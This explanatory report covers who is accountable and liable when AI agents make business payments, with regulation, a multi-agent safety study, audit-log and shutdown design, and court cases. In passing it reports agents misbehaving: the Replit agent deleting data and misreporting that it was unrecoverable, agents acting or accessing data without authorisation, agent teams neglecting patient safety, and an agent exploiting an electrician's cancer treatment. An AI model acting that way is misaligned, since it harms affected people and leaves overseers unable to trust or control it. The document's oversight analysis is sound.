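The law requires some financial firms to name responsible individuals. The software company Curvestone explains that under the UK's senior managers regime, the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) approves named people for senior functions, and each has a statement of their responsibilities. They must take reasonable steps to prevent rule breaches in their area. Regulators can act against a senior manager who fails to do so, according to the law firm Addleshaw Goddard. A manager is therefore not automatically at fault when an agent makes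 a mistake, and much depends on what the manager did beforehand.

The Mills Review, a July 2026 report for the FCA on AI in retail finance, considered whether this still works when software makes more of the decisions. Skadden's *FCA’s Mills Review Charts a Course for AI-Enabled Retail Financial Services* (2026) reports that no respondent wanted to change the accountability model, and that the review found it effective where AI works in operator, collaborator and consultant modes. These are the first three of the five user roles in the first section. The guided payments agent falls under the fourth, approver, so the finding does not cover agents like it.

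The review recommends that the FCA clarify how the rules apply when decisions are spread across several systems. It also recommends that firms demonstrate good outcomes through continuous monitoring, because a single validation is weak evidence of how a system will behave later. The law firm Slaughter and May notes that the FCA will not write a separate AI rulebook, though the law firm expected a guide to good and poor practice later in 2026.

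Nandakumara says that Australia's prudential regulator, APRA, also expects a named person to be accountable for AI outcomes. In its 30 April letter to banks, insurers and pension trustees, APRA (2026) expects "ownership and accountability across the AI lifecycle", from design to decommissioning, and an inventory of AI tools and uses. But it does not ask firms to make one named person accountable for AI, and it said at the time that it was not proposing additional requirements.

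The personal duty in Australia comes from a separate law, the Financial Accountability Regime. The law firm Thomsons says that each "accountable person" under the regime must take reasonable steps, and that this duty covers AI. MinterEllison, another law firm, says these executives need to keep up with how AI affects the functions they run. Many will find this difficult. APRA examined a group of large institutions and found that they had not yet adapted their identity and access management to AI agents, and that few monitored their AI continuously.

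None of these rules binds a firm that only pays its own suppliers, but the firm can still ask what evidence of reasonable steps its finance manager could produce after a loss. A current mandate, recent audit results and a record of how many planted errors the reviewers caught would be good evidence, unlike a signed policy that nobody has opened since.

### When a team of agents loses track of responsibility

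Responsibility can also get lost among the agents themselves. In *Aligning AI Teams*, Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) gave the same jobs to a single agent and to a team of agents running on the same model. One job was to write software that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection. The software had to catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost per patient to $1,000 or less.

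No software could both catch 95% of sepsis cases and meet the cost goal. Of the 100 patients in the test, 28 had sepsis, so catching 95% meant treating at least 27. Treatment cost $4,000 per patient and discharge cost $500, so even treating only 27 patients, all with sepsis, would cost an average of $1,445 across the 100. The agents knew both goals and had to decide how much safety to give up.

In the team, one agent acted as project manager and split the work among eight coding agents. With Claude Mythos Preview, the most capable model tested, the share of sepsis cases caught by the team's software was 59 percentage points lower than the share caught by the single agent's. The gap was 36 points with Opus 4.7 and 35 with Opus 4.6, but only about 5 with Opus 4.1 and 1 with Sonnet 4.6. On a second task, building a news recommender that had to balance views against misinformation, Mythos Preview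 had the smallest gap, at 3 points, while the other models had gaps of 12 to 17. A deployer therefore can't predict how a team will behave from tests of a single agent, or from the same team's results on another task.

Srinivasan and colleagues attribute much of the sepsis gap to *diffusion of responsibility*, a term from research on why bystanders in a group often fail to help. Agents in the team were less likely to test the assembled software on real data, so they were less likely to discover that it missed sick patients. Agents that did discover this were less likely to fix it, because the problem was outside their own part of the job.

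Across all five models, the single agent scored about 24 points higher than the team. Once the researchers accounted for whether any agent had tested the software, found the harm and tried to fix it, the difference fell to about 4 points and was no longer statistically significant. This fits their explanation but does not prove it, because they observed these behaviours rather than assigning them at random. In the news job, the behaviours consistently helped explain the gap only with Opus 4.7.

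The researchers then tried to close the gap:

| Change to the team | Effect on the sepsis task |
|---|---|
| One coding agent becomes safety lead, responsible for the whole system and free to change any file | Average gain of 26 points over the ordinary team, though uneven with two models |
| The project manager writes a safety specification for everyone | Average gain of 15 points |
| Both together | Average gain of 32 points, and the most reliable result |
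| Group chat | Partial improvement with two models |
| Agents review each other's work, with or without a focus on safety | No reliable improvement |
| Every coding agent is told that it is personally responsible for safety | No reliable improvement |

The safety lead worked because one agent tested the whole system and could repair it. The document made every agent responsible but gave no particular agent that job, so agents became more cautious within their own parts without testing the whole system more often.

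All the models came from Anthropic, which also employs two of the researchers, and the tasks forced a conflict between safety and business goals. On the news job, the combined remedy scored 8 points lower than the single agent with Opus 4.6. Ordinary payments involve less dramatic choices, but they can also require a check that no agent is assigned to make. Suppose a supplier with offices in two countries sends the same bill from each. The agent for domestic suppliers receives one valid invoice, the agent for foreign suppliers receives another, and neither has the job of comparing them.

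The payments firm could make one agent, the lead, responsible for finding duplicates across both lists. In the experiment, the lead could change any file, but the firm should give its own lead much less power. It needs to be able to read both lists and put a payment on hold, but not make payments. The finance manager still owns the result, since an agent cannot answer to the firm for a loss.

### What a log entry should contain

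To investigate a payment, the firm has to establish what happened, who or what authorised it, and what changed. Microsoft recommends recording the agent's identity, any user it acted for, the role it used, the limits in force, the resource, the action and the time. Zhou and Zhang add the version of the mandate that authorised the action.

Here is one entry for each version of the payments agent:

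| Field | Instructed agent | Guided agent |
|---|---|---|
| Time | 3 December 2026, 10:14:07 | 3 December 2026, 16:00:03 |
| Reference | P-20931 | P-20978 |
| Agent | payments-agent | supplier-agent |
| Acting for | clerk@firm.example | No user |
| Authority | The clerk's request at 10:13:52: "pay invoice 4711, €3,200" | Mandate version 3, signed by the finance manager on 1 October, expires 1 January |
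| Role | Invoice payer | Supplier payments |
| Limits in force | Invoice 4711 only; €5,000 per invoice | €10,000 per invoice; €369,000 left this month |
| Approval | Not required | Not required |
| Reason for the action | Requested by the clerk | 3% discount for paying 20 days early, worth 56% a year against a minimum of 8% |
| Action | Pay €3,200 into the account on file | Pay €8,730 for invoice 4790 into the printer's account on file |
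| Bank's reply | Confirmed | None yet |
| What changed | Invoice 4711 went from "open" to "paid" | Invoice 4790 went from "open" to "outcome unknown"; €8,730 reserved, leaving €360,270 |

The first entry identifies the clerk directly. The second lists no user, so only the mandate version links it to a person. Without that version, an investigator would know which agent paid the printer but not who had allowed the agent to do so.

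The payment should keep the same reference number from the agent's software through the tool call to the payment system and the bank. Otherwise the investigator has to match records by time and amount, which fails when the agent makes two €9,000 payments in the same minute. When the bank replies about invoice 4790, the system should add a new entry with the same reference and leave the old one unchanged, so the firm can see what it knew at each moment.

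The payment system should write these entries, and the agent should not be able to edit them. An agent's own account may be wrong. The Replit agent, for example, wrongly told Jason Lemkin that nobody could restore the deleted data. IMDA cautions that a model's written reasoning may not faithfully explain its actions. The firm can keep that reasoning as a clue, but the "reason" field above comes from the software that calculated the discount. Microsoft calls a log of only the model's responses useless for forensic work because it omits the tool calls and the decisions to allow them.

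The log should also include refused requests. If the payment system blocks four attempts to pay an unknown supplier, the firm has a reason to find out what the agent was reading. At 600 actions a day, the log will grow by about 219,000 entries a year, so staff must be able to search it by invoice, supplier and mandate version.

The firm can test the log by picking a few payments each month and asking someone outside the finance team to explain them from the records alone. If that person has to ask the IT department who authorised a payment, the log is missing information it should contain.

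### Few companies can trace every action

In October 2026 Illumio published a survey of 1,100 IT and security decision-makers in 10 markets. According to Zorz, 70% of them let AI make decisions and take actions that would have needed a person's approval a year earlier. While 84% said they could see how AI systems access their data and systems, only 49% said they could see and audit every action an agent takes.

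So at least 35% of the respondents say they have visibility but cannot trace everything their agents do. They may know that an agent is connected to the payment system but not which payments it made or why.

*Illumio warns AI authority is outpacing security controls* (Lagonsin, 2026) reports that 76% of organisations had at least one AI-related security issue or warning sign in the past year. At 26%, an agent or tool had connected to a system without security approval. At 24%, AI had accessed data it should not have, and 24% reported an unauthorised action. The true figures may be higher, because an organisation that can't audit its agents will miss some of what they do.

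Illumio sells security products that limit which systems can connect to each other, and it concludes from the survey that companies should limit what AI can reach. Much of the independent research on agents supports that advice, but Illumio stands to gain if the problem looks large. The survey figures are also based on what respondents believe about their own systems.

Other security vendors have published different numbers. IDM's *AI Agent Security Gaps Widen* describes a Rubrik survey of more than 1,600 IT and security leaders, in which only 23% reported full visibility into the agents they run. Rubrik thinks even that is probably too high. Pogorelec's *40% of organizations struggle to retrace AI agents' actions* (2026) covers a November report from Palo Alto Networks, whose 40% figure is closer to Illumio's. Much of the spread, from 23% to 84%, probably comes from how the questions were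 worded. "Visibility" can mean knowing which agents exist, seeing what they connect to or being able to reconstruct a particular payment, and only the last will help the firm recover its money.

### Stopping the agent step by step

An off-switch that only closes the agent's chat window may leave its access intact. To stop the payments agent properly, the firm has to do five things:

1. Cut off its access. The firm disables the agent's account and cancels its tokens, including any that let it obtain new ones. Microsoft stresses that a shutdown must invalidate both credentials and tokens.
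2. Stop the agents it has given work to. Zhou and Zhang point out that a sub-agent can carry on after the agent that assigned its task has changed plans. If the translation agent also works for the sales department, the firm cancels only the authority that came from the payments agent. A system called VERA, which their survey describes, keeps a shared agent's access while it has at least one other valid source of authority.
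3. Intercept requests already on their way. Cancelling the agent's credentials does not cancel a payment it has submitted, so staff have to remove it from the queue or contact the bank.
4. Find out what happened to requests without a reply.
5. Repair the damage, for example by asking for refunds and correcting records.

What the firm can still prevent depends on how far each action has got. Suppose the finance manager stops the guided agent at 16:05 on 3 December:

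| Payment | Status at 16:05 | Effect of cancelling the agent's access | What staff still have to do |
|---|---|---|---|
| €4,000 to the electrician | Chosen by the agent, not yet submitted | Prevents the payment | Pay the bill themselves if it is due |
| €6,500 to a haulier | In tomorrow's queue | None, unless the payment system checks the agent's authority again before sending | Remove it from the queue and check it |
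| €8,730 to the printer | Sent to the bank, no reply | Prevents the agent from trying again | Ask the bank, and keep the money reserved |
| €2,000 to a cleaning company | Confirmed by the bank | None | Ask for a refund if the payment was wrong |

The printer's payment is the most difficult to resolve. The bank may detect and ignore a repeated request, but Zhou and Zhang note that a service can prevent duplicates without reporting whether the first request succeeded. Staff need to find out from the bank or the account statement whether the original payment went through.

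People can still cause a double payment after the agent has stopped. A clerk who knows the agent is off might see invoice 4790 still listed as unpaid and pay it through the bank's website, where the firm's duplicate check does not apply. If the first payment also went through, the printer receives €17,460. The invoice screen should therefore show "outcome unknown" to staff as well as to agents.

Some of an agent's actions cannot be undone. A refund can return the money from a mistaken payment, but no similar remedy exists for a disclosure. If the agent has emailed one printing company's prices to another, the second company will still know them after staff cancel the agent's access. The agent's saved notes and any summaries it has passed to other agents will also remain until staff find and delete them.

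### How quickly the firm can act

In a survey of 600 security chiefs by the vendor Trellix, detection and response took 15 hours on average (Pogorelec, 2026, *Most companies count AI agents as insiders, and CISOs worry about their own liability*). The guided agent would take about 375 actions in that time. A fast off-switch does little to limit harm before anyone notices a problem, so the firm also needs limits such as the €40,000 daily cap.

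Stopping the agent should be easier than restarting it. The firm can let anyone in the finance team stop it, because a needless stop only means that a few suppliers are paid late. The finance manager should decide when the agent resumes, once the head of security has confirmed that the cause of the stop is fixed. Each time the mandate changes, it gets a new version number, so that the log shows which version each payment was made under.

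The instructed agent is easier to stop because it does nothing between requests. When the firm blocks a clerk, it still has to cancel the agent's own token, and it should be able to block one clerk's requests without stopping the agent for everyone else.

Microsoft recommends rehearsing these steps, including disabling the agent, replacing its credentials and reversing common mistakes. The payments firm could rehearse on a copy of its payment system, with one payment in the queue and another awaiting the bank's reply. Staff would time the stop, then check that the system rejects the old token.

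Someone also has to pay the suppliers while the agent is off. APRA requires financial institutions that use AI in critical operations to have credible fallback processes. A smaller firm can manage with a daily list of bills due in the next week, stored where staff can open it without the agent. During the rehearsal, a clerk should pay a few test invoices from that list.

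## Who is liable when an agent causes harm

The firm's records can show which agent made a bad payment and who authorised it, but not who must bear the loss or compensate an outsider the agent has harmed. The law has long dealt with people who act on behalf of others, and it distinguishes carrying out an order from pursuing a general goal, much as this report distinguishes instructed from guided agents.

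### Express and implied authority

In agency law, a *principal* asks another person to act on the principal's behalf and under the principal's control. Lawyers call that other person an agent, but "representative" is less confusing when AI agents are also involved.

A representative has *express authority* to do what the principal has ordered and *implied authority* to do whatever is reasonably needed to carry out the order. If a director tells an employee to buy a particular van for €30,000, the employee has express authority to buy it. Implied authority covers having the van inspected and signing the registration papers, but not selling the firm's old van.

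When the principal sets only a goal, most of the representative's authority is implied. An employee told to "keep the vans running" may choose a garage and agree to routine repairs, although the director mentioned neither. The *Restatement (Third) of Agency*, a 2006 summary of American law by the American Law Institute, limits this authority to what the representative reasonably understands the principal to want at the time. An employee who knows that the firm is short of cash can't assume they have authority to buy a new engine.

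The payments firm's two agents would differ in the same way if they were people. The instruction "Pay invoice 4711, €3,200" implies permission to open the invoice and look up the bank details. The goal of paying suppliers on time and taking worthwhile discounts also implies permission to query a bill or choose a payment date, but not to borrow money to fund a discount.

If a human representative exceeds their authority, the principal can usually claim the loss from the representative. The principal may still have to honour the deal if the principal's own conduct gave the outsider good reason to believe that the representative had the necessary power, which is known as *apparent authority*. If the principal's conduct gave no such reason, the outsider can usually claim from the representative instead.

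Nobody can sue an AI agent, which has no legal personality and no money. People harmed by one therefore lose the claims they would have had against a human representative, and much of the argument about AI liability is about who should be liable instead.

### Why software is not a legal agent

Under the Restatement, agency exists only between persons who have both agreed to it. Its commentary states that a computer program cannot be a principal or an agent. A program is an instrument of the person who uses it, and if it malfunctions, even unexpectedly, that person faces the same legal consequences as with any other tool. American courts often follow the Restatement, although it is not a statute.

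If the firm's payments agent sends €3,200 to a supplier, the firm has made that payment. Whether the firm was at fault is a separate question. An employer is generally liable when an employee carelessly harms somebody while working, even if the employer did nothing wrong. Software can't be careless in the legal sense, so the injured person usually has to prove that the deployer chose, set up or supervised it badly, or that the product was defective. A firm that replaces a clerk with software could therefore become harder to sue for the same mistake.

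### Contracts made by software

Nearly every US state has adopted the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act (UETA), a 1999 model law that covers contracts made by software. It defines an "electronic agent" as a program that someone uses to start an action or respond to one without a person's review. Despite the name, an electronic agent is a tool and not a legal agent.

Section 14 of UETA allows two such programs to form a contract even if no individual knew what the programs were doing or read the terms. It also allows a program and a person to form one. Section 9 attributes an electronic record to a person if it was that person's act, and the official comments extend this to the acts of the person's electronic agent. If the guided payments agent accepts a discount from the printing company's sales agent overnight, the firm can't escape the deal merely because no employee knew about it at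 the time.

The drafters assumed that programs would act only as programmed. In their comments, they anticipated that programs might one day act autonomously, and they left it to the courts to adapt the definition.

UETA also sometimes lets an individual cancel a transaction if they made an error while dealing with a program that gave them no chance to correct it. This rule doesn't protect firms. If a firm's own agent orders 1,000 boxes of paper instead of 100, the firm has to rely on the ordinary law of mistake, which is more likely to help if the seller must have noticed the error.

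Courts held companies to their computers' actions even earlier. Sookman's *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024) cites an American appeals case reported in 1972, in which an insurer had to honour a policy renewal its computer had made.

### Moffatt v. Air Canada

Jake Moffatt was booking a flight to a grandmother's funeral when Air Canada's chatbot suggested that passengers could apply for the cheaper bereavement fare after travelling. Another page of the airline's website contradicted this, and Moffatt claimed the difference in fare. Air Canada argued that it was not liable for what the chatbot said. In February 2024 the Civil Resolution Tribunal of British Columbia, which handles small claims, called this "a remarkable submission" because the argument treated the chatbot as a separate legal entity. The tribunal held that the chatbot was part of Air Canada's website and awarded Moffatt $650.88 in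 damages (Thompson, 2024, *Airline ordered to compensate a B.C. man*).

The tribunal held Air Canada liable because the airline owed its customers a duty of care and had not taken reasonable care to keep the chatbot accurate, so liability was not automatic. Sookman points out that Air Canada gave no evidence about how the chatbot worked, and could have tried to show that it had trained and tested the chatbot carefully. The airline also does not appear to have relied on any terms disclaiming responsibility for the chatbot's errors.

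According to an article that Sookman cites in an update, the chatbot did not use AI. The decision therefore gives good support for treating a company's software as the company's own, but little guidance on how much care a deployer must take with a language model. If the payments agent tells an electrician that €2,000 will arrive on Friday, and the electrician relies on that to buy materials, the firm could not defend itself by arguing that only the agent had made the promise, though it might still argue that it had taken reasonable care.

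### Mobley v. Workday

Workday sells software that companies use to receive and screen job applications. Derek Mobley, who is Black, over 40 and has anxiety and depression, applied for more than 100 jobs through its platform and got none of them. He submitted one application at 12:55 a.m. and received a rejection less than an hour later. Mobley sued Workday instead of the employers, alleging that its screening tools discriminated by race, age and disability.

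American discrimination law covers employers and "any agent of" an employer. Workday argued that it was only a software vendor, but in July 2024 Judge Rita Lin let the main claims proceed. Her *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Motion to Dismiss* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2024) holds that a company can be an employer's agent if the employer has delegated a traditional function to it, such as rejecting applicants. Under this theory, the legal agent is Workday, not its software.

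The order distinguishes tools that help make a decision from tools that only carry one out. If an employer sorts applicants by birthdate in a spreadsheet, removes everyone over 40, and emails the rejections, neither the spreadsheet's maker nor the email provider is the employer's agent. Workday's tools allegedly did more than apply the employers' criteria "in a rote way", because they recommended some candidates and rejected others.

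At the hearing, the judge asked about a vendor that sells a tool secretly designed to reject everyone who attended a historically Black college. Employers who use the tool don't know this, so they have not discriminated intentionally. If the vendor could not be liable as their agent, apparently nobody would be liable for intentional discrimination.

The judge dismissed the claims that Workday had discriminated on purpose, because Mobley had not alleged enough facts. In June 2026 the court also allowed claims under California law to proceed, although many of the applicants live elsewhere. Duane Morris' *The Class Action Weekly Wire* explains that an employer's agent can be directly liable under that law for its own discriminatory conduct. Workday denies the allegations and says its tools look only at job qualifications, according to Claims Journal's *Workday Must Face California Lawsuit Over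 AI Bias in Job Screening Tools* (2026).

No court has yet decided whether Workday's software discriminated against anyone. More than 15,000 people have joined the age discrimination claim against the company. On 10 November 2026 Workday asked the court to stop them from suing as a group, and to refuse wider class actions that could include millions of applicants. Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026) reports Workday's argument that each customer switches on and configures the features, and that recruiters decide whom to reject. Workday also says there is no evidence that its AI scored most of those who joined. The hearing is on 9 March 2027.

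### Amazon v. Perplexity

Perplexity's web browser, Comet, has an optional AI assistant that can shop for the user. When a user asks it to find a product on Amazon, the assistant takes screenshots of the page and sends them to Perplexity's servers, which return instructions on where to go next. Amazon told Perplexity to stop, then sued under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main federal law against hacking.

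On 9 March 2026 a district judge found strong evidence that Perplexity had broken the law and barred it from using AI agents on Amazon's systems, according to Jones Day's *Authorized by the User, Blocked by the Platform* (2026). The Ninth Circuit suspended the order during the appeal, then overturned it on 4 August. WSGR Data Advisor's *Ninth Circuit Addresses CFAA and Agentic AI Tools in Groundbreaking Decision* (2026) describes the court as the first federal appeals court to consider how the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), the federal hacking law, applies to such agents.

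The dispute depended on who had "accessed" Amazon's computers. The appeals court called the assistant "a tool, not a person for statutory purposes", and concluded that the user had gained access with the assistant's help. *Amazon loses injunction blocking Perplexity's AI shopping agent* (Rijo, 2026) explains that the browser runs on the user's own computer, and that the court did not regard receiving screenshots and returning instructions as entering Amazon's servers. Amazon's claim under California's equivalent law failed for the same reason.

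The court was also concerned that Amazon's reading could expose ordinary users to criminal liability for using an agent. On 10 September it rejected another Amazon attempt to block the assistant, according to MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026).

The ruling was on a preliminary order, so the case continues in the district court. The judges decided only the question of access under the hacking laws. According to *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon* (McCarthy, 2026), they expressly left open whether Perplexity could be liable for the assistant's actions in other contexts, including claims for ordinary civil wrongs.

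In comments on McCarthy's article, the blog's host, Eric Goldman, says that if the user is the one who accesses the site, Amazon may have claims against the user. The court noted that Amazon can still regulate access through its terms of service. The payments firm faces the same risk if its agent logs in to a supplier's website whose terms ban automated access. Goldman also thinks a provider that does more to help its users could become the legally relevant actor, though nobody yet knows how much more.

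The Perplexity and Workday rulings do not establish a general rule on liability, because the courts were interpreting different words in different laws, "access" in Perplexity's case and "agent" in Workday's. The facts might suggest that a supplier is more exposed when its product has more discretion, since Perplexity's assistant worked at a user's direction, while employers had allegedly handed part of a decision to Workday's tools. The Ninth Circuit found little or no case law on who is responsible for AI agents.

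### California's AB 316

Since 1 January 2026, California has barred defendants who "developed, modified, or used" AI from arguing that the AI caused the harm autonomously. The statute, *Civil Code section 1714.46*, defines AI as a system that "varies in its level of autonomy", so the rule covers both agents that follow instructions and agents that act under general guidance.

The statute, AB 316, does not make anyone automatically liable. An injured person still has to prove their case, and the defendant can still argue that something else caused the harm, that nobody could have foreseen it, or that another company was partly at fault. The law firm Baker Botts calls the prohibition narrow but targeted.

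If the payments firm did business in California and its agent harmed a supplier, AB 316 would bar the firm from arguing in its defense that the agent had made its own decision. The firm could still argue that the company that sold the agent had ignored a known fault. That company could not blame the agent's decision either, because it had developed the AI. AB 316 does not specify how a court should divide the loss between them.

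### The EU AI Act and product liability

The EU AI Act requires human oversight of *high-risk* systems, such as those that screen job applicants or assess people's creditworthiness. Under Article 14, providers, the companies that develop such systems or market them under their own name, must design them so that a person can understand their limits, disregard or reverse their output, and stop them. The design must also help that person stay aware of the tendency to trust the system too much.

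Article 26 requires deployers to use the system according to its instructions, assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and monitor how it works. They must keep any logs they control for at least six months. If they have reason to think the system presents a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights, they must suspend its use and inform the provider.

These duties do not apply yet. The Digital Omnibus on AI, which amends the Act, took effect on 27 July 2026, according to Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026). It postponed the rules for the high-risk uses listed in Annex III, such as recruitment and credit scoring, to 2 December 2027, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*. The rules for AI in regulated products, such as medical devices, follow in 2028.

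Paying invoices is not on the high-risk list. The firm could come within the Act's scope if it also had the agent judge whether a self-employed electrician is creditworthy. Even then, Articles 14 and 26 give nobody a right to compensation. Regulators can fine a company that breaches them, and an injured person might use the breach as evidence of carelessness under national law. The European Commission proposed a separate directive on AI liability in 2022 but withdrew it in 2025.

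The new Product Liability Directive applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026 and treats software, including AI, as a product. To get compensation, an injured person has to show that the product was defective and caused the damage, but not that the manufacturer was careless. If a language model built into a product caused the defect, the company that supplied the model can be liable along with the product's manufacturer.

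A manufacturer can escape liability if the scientific and technical knowledge of the time did not allow anyone to discover the defect, although EU countries may restrict this defence. According to the directive's preamble, a company that designs a product able to develop unpredictable behaviour should remain liable for the harm that behaviour causes.

The directive protects only individuals, and it covers death, injury, damage to property and loss of data. It excludes property used only for professional purposes and data used even partly for professional purposes. A person may have a claim if an AI agent destroys their personal photographs. The payments firm could not use the directive to recover a mistaken bank transfer, because it is a company and has lost only money.

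### Controllers and processors

The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) already divides responsibility according to who gives the instructions. A *controller* decides why and how to use personal data. A *processor* handles the data on the controller's behalf and, under Article 28, only on the controller's documented instructions. If a processor breaks the rules by deciding for itself why and how to use the data, the law treats it as a controller for that processing, with a controller's full responsibilities.

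An AI agent cannot be a controller or a processor, because only people and organisations can hold those roles. If the payments agent runs on a software company's servers, the firm will usually be the controller and the software company the processor. The clerk's request to pay a sole trader's invoice can count as an instruction if the firm records it. The guided agent's written mandate can also count as an instruction, because a processor may choose some of the technical methods as long as the controller sets the purpose.

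If the software company uses the suppliers' emails to train a product that it sells to other customers, without the firm's authorisation, it has chosen a purpose of its own and become a controller for that training. The wide discretion that the firm gave the agent is no defence, because the firm gave it for paying suppliers.

Liability is less clear when the agent does something that neither company chose. In the earlier example, the agent used an electrician's cancer treatment to bargain for a discount. The software company did not set that purpose, so it probably does not become a controller merely because its model behaved unexpectedly. The firm used the agent for its own business and would be primarily liable to the electrician. The electrician could also claim from the software company if that company had breached its duties as a processor, such as those on security.

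If both companies are responsible for the same damage, Article 82 of the GDPR lets the injured person recover the full amount from either. The company that pays can then claim the other's share. The rules may change, because a separate proposal to amend the GDPR was still awaiting final approval when the EU published its AI amendments in July 2026, according to Garrigues' *AI Digital Omnibus Regulation has been published*.

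### Should the deployer always pay?

Ian Ayres and Jack Balkin argue in *The Law of AI is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions* (2024) that the law should judge the people and organisations behind an AI system by objective standards, such as what a reasonable person would have done. They reason that many legal rules depend on what somebody intended, and software has no intentions. They add that using an AI agent instead of a human one should not reduce anyone's duty of care.

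This is a strong reason to hold the deployer liable. The payments firm chose to use the agent, profits from it and sets its limits. An electrician harmed by the agent knows the firm, but cannot find out whether the fault lay in the mandate, the agent program or the language model. If the electrician had to identify the right company before claiming, many valid claims would fail. Ayres and Balkin would also hold the companies that design AI to objective standards, so the deployer is not the only possible defendant under their argument.

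Noam Kolt's *Governing AI Agents* (2025) gives reasons for suppliers to share liability. Kolt draws on the economics of delegation, which studies what happens when representatives know more than the people they work for. The usual remedies are to reward good work, monitor it and punish misconduct. Kolt doubts that these will work well for AI agents, which may act at great speed and scale and make decisions that people can't interpret. If so, making only the deployer pay puts the loss on a company with limited power to prevent it.

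The cost of preventing harm also matters in deciding who should be liable. Suppose a supplier sells the same payments agent to 500 firms, and each firm has a 5% chance per year of losing €9,800 through a fault in it. The expected annual loss is €490 per firm and €245,000 in total. A firm could prevent its own loss with an extra check, but at €1,000 a year the check costs more than the expected loss. The supplier could fix the fault for everyone for €50,000. If the firms bear all the losses, the supplier has reason to do this only if customers notice that its product is more reliable. If the supplier bears them, the fix saves it an expected €195,000 in the first year.

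When an error comes from the customer's own data, the customer is better placed than the supplier to prevent it. If a firm has not recorded that it sent goods back, no change to the model will show that the invoice is no longer due, but a warehouse worker could record the return in a minute. Workday similarly notes that more than 11,500 organisations use its software and that each one configures the AI features. A supplier that had to pay for every customer's mistakes would also pass the cost on to careful customers, or stop serving small firms.

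In negligence cases, courts generally ask whether the kind of harm was foreseeable, not whether anyone could have predicted the exact event. This weakens the argument, which suppliers sometimes make, that they should not pay for behaviour nobody could have foreseen. After tests like those of Zhang and colleagues, any supplier can foresee that an agent with permission to delete emails may delete the wrong ones, even if nobody could predict which ones. Deployers can foresee this too, so the argument doesn't help them much either.

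The two positions are easier to reconcile if the injured person's claim is handled separately from the question of who finally bears the loss. The deployer could compensate the electrician, then recover a share from the supplier based on how much of the harm each could have prevented. The GDPR already allows this for data protection claims. However, a small deployer may struggle to recover the supplier's share if it signed away most of its rights when it bought the product.

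### Contract terms that shift the loss

The firm and its supplier can agree by contract which of them finally bears a loss, but they can't normally take away an outsider's rights. If the agent harms an electrician, a clause making the supplier responsible does not stop the electrician from claiming against the firm.

| Term | What it does | What the payments firm should check |
|---|---|---|
| Warranty | The supplier promises that the product will do certain things | Is the promise specific, such as "pays only the invoice named in the request"? |
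| Indemnity | One side covers certain losses or claims that the other faces | Does it include money the firm loses itself, or only claims by outsiders? |
| Liability cap | Limits how much the supplier pays in total, often to a year's fees | Is the cap higher than the agent could lose in a day? |
| Exclusion | Removes some losses altogether, such as lost profits | Does it also exclude mistaken payments? |
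| Responsibility clause | Makes the customer answerable for everything done through its account | Is there an exception for faults in the product? |
| Audit and notice rights | Let the customer inspect records and learn of changes | Must the supplier give notice before it changes the model? |

Lawyers at Duane Morris advise employers that buy AI hiring tools to review warranties, indemnities and audit rights. The same review is worthwhile for a payments agent, especially of any cap on the supplier's liability. If the supplier charges €6,000 a year and limits its liability to one year's fees, the firm can recover no more than €6,000 from it, even if the agent spends its full €40,000 daily limit on false invoices and the supplier is entirely to blame. A small firm may not be able to negotiate a higher cap, but it can lower the daily limit, or insure the difference if its insurer covers losses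 caused by AI.

Terms can also affect a firm's liability to outsiders who deal with its agent. The firm might add a notice to the agent's emails saying that no promise is binding until a person confirms it. This could make it less reasonable for a supplier to rely on a mistaken promise, but only if the firm follows the notice itself. If it has honoured the agent's unconfirmed promises for months, suppliers have good reason to ignore the notice.

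### A wrong payment of €9,800

The firm returned a delivery of chairs to a furniture company and no longer owes the €9,800 on invoice 4717. The warehouse recorded the return in its own system, but the invoice is still open in the payment system.

In the instructed version, the clerk types "pay invoice 4711, €3,200". The agent confuses 4711 with 4717 and pays the wrong invoice. The clerk's €5,000 limit should have stopped the payment, but the IT department had put that limit only in the agent's written instructions.

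In the guided version, no clerk is involved. The agent finds invoice 4717 among the bills due that week. The invoice matches an order, the furniture company is a known supplier, and the amount is below the €10,000 approval threshold, so the agent pays it.

| | On an instruction | Under guidance |
|---|---|---|
| Did the authority cover the payment? | No. The clerk ordered a different payment | Unclear. The mandate covers "valid invoices", and this one passed every check the firm had set |
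| Who made the payment, in law? | The firm | The firm |
| Can the firm reclaim it from the furniture company? | Usually, as money that was not owed | Usually, as money that was not owed |
| Who at the firm may be at fault? | Whoever failed to enforce the €5,000 limit, but not the clerk | Whoever left the warehouse's returns out of the payment checks |
| How strong is a claim against the agent's supplier? | Fairly strong, because the agent departed from a clear instruction | Weak, unless the supplier had promised that the agent would check for returns |

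In both versions, the firm should first ask the furniture company for its money back. If that company has gone bankrupt, the firm may recover little or nothing from it, and the dispute with the agent's supplier becomes important. The bank is unlikely to be liable, because it followed a valid order from the firm's system. In the instructed version, the firm also still owes €3,200 on invoice 4711, even though its agent paid somebody else.

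Suppose the firm recovers nothing from the furniture company, and a court finds the agent's supplier 70% responsible in the instructed version and 20% in the guided one. These shares are invented, and a real court might choose very different ones. With the €6,000 cap, the loss would fall like this:

| | On an instruction | Under guidance |
|---|---|---|
| Supplier's share of €9,800 | €6,860 | €1,960 |
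| What the supplier pays after the cap | €6,000 | €1,960 |
| What the firm bears | €3,800 | €7,840 |

The result would be similar if the firm had hired an outside bookkeeper. A bookkeeper who paid the wrong invoice contrary to a clear instruction would have exceeded their authority, and the firm could claim the loss from them. A bookkeeper with general responsibility for the bills, who reasonably believed that the firm still owed this one, would have acted within their authority. The firm would then bear the loss, unless the bookkeeper had been careless in not asking the warehouse.

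When an agent will act under general guidance, the firm can improve its position before it signs the contract. It could give the agent access to the warehouse's record of returns and have the supplier promise that the agent will check every invoice against it. If the agent then paid for the chairs anyway, the firm would have a specific broken promise to rely on, much like the clerk's instruction to pay invoice 4711.
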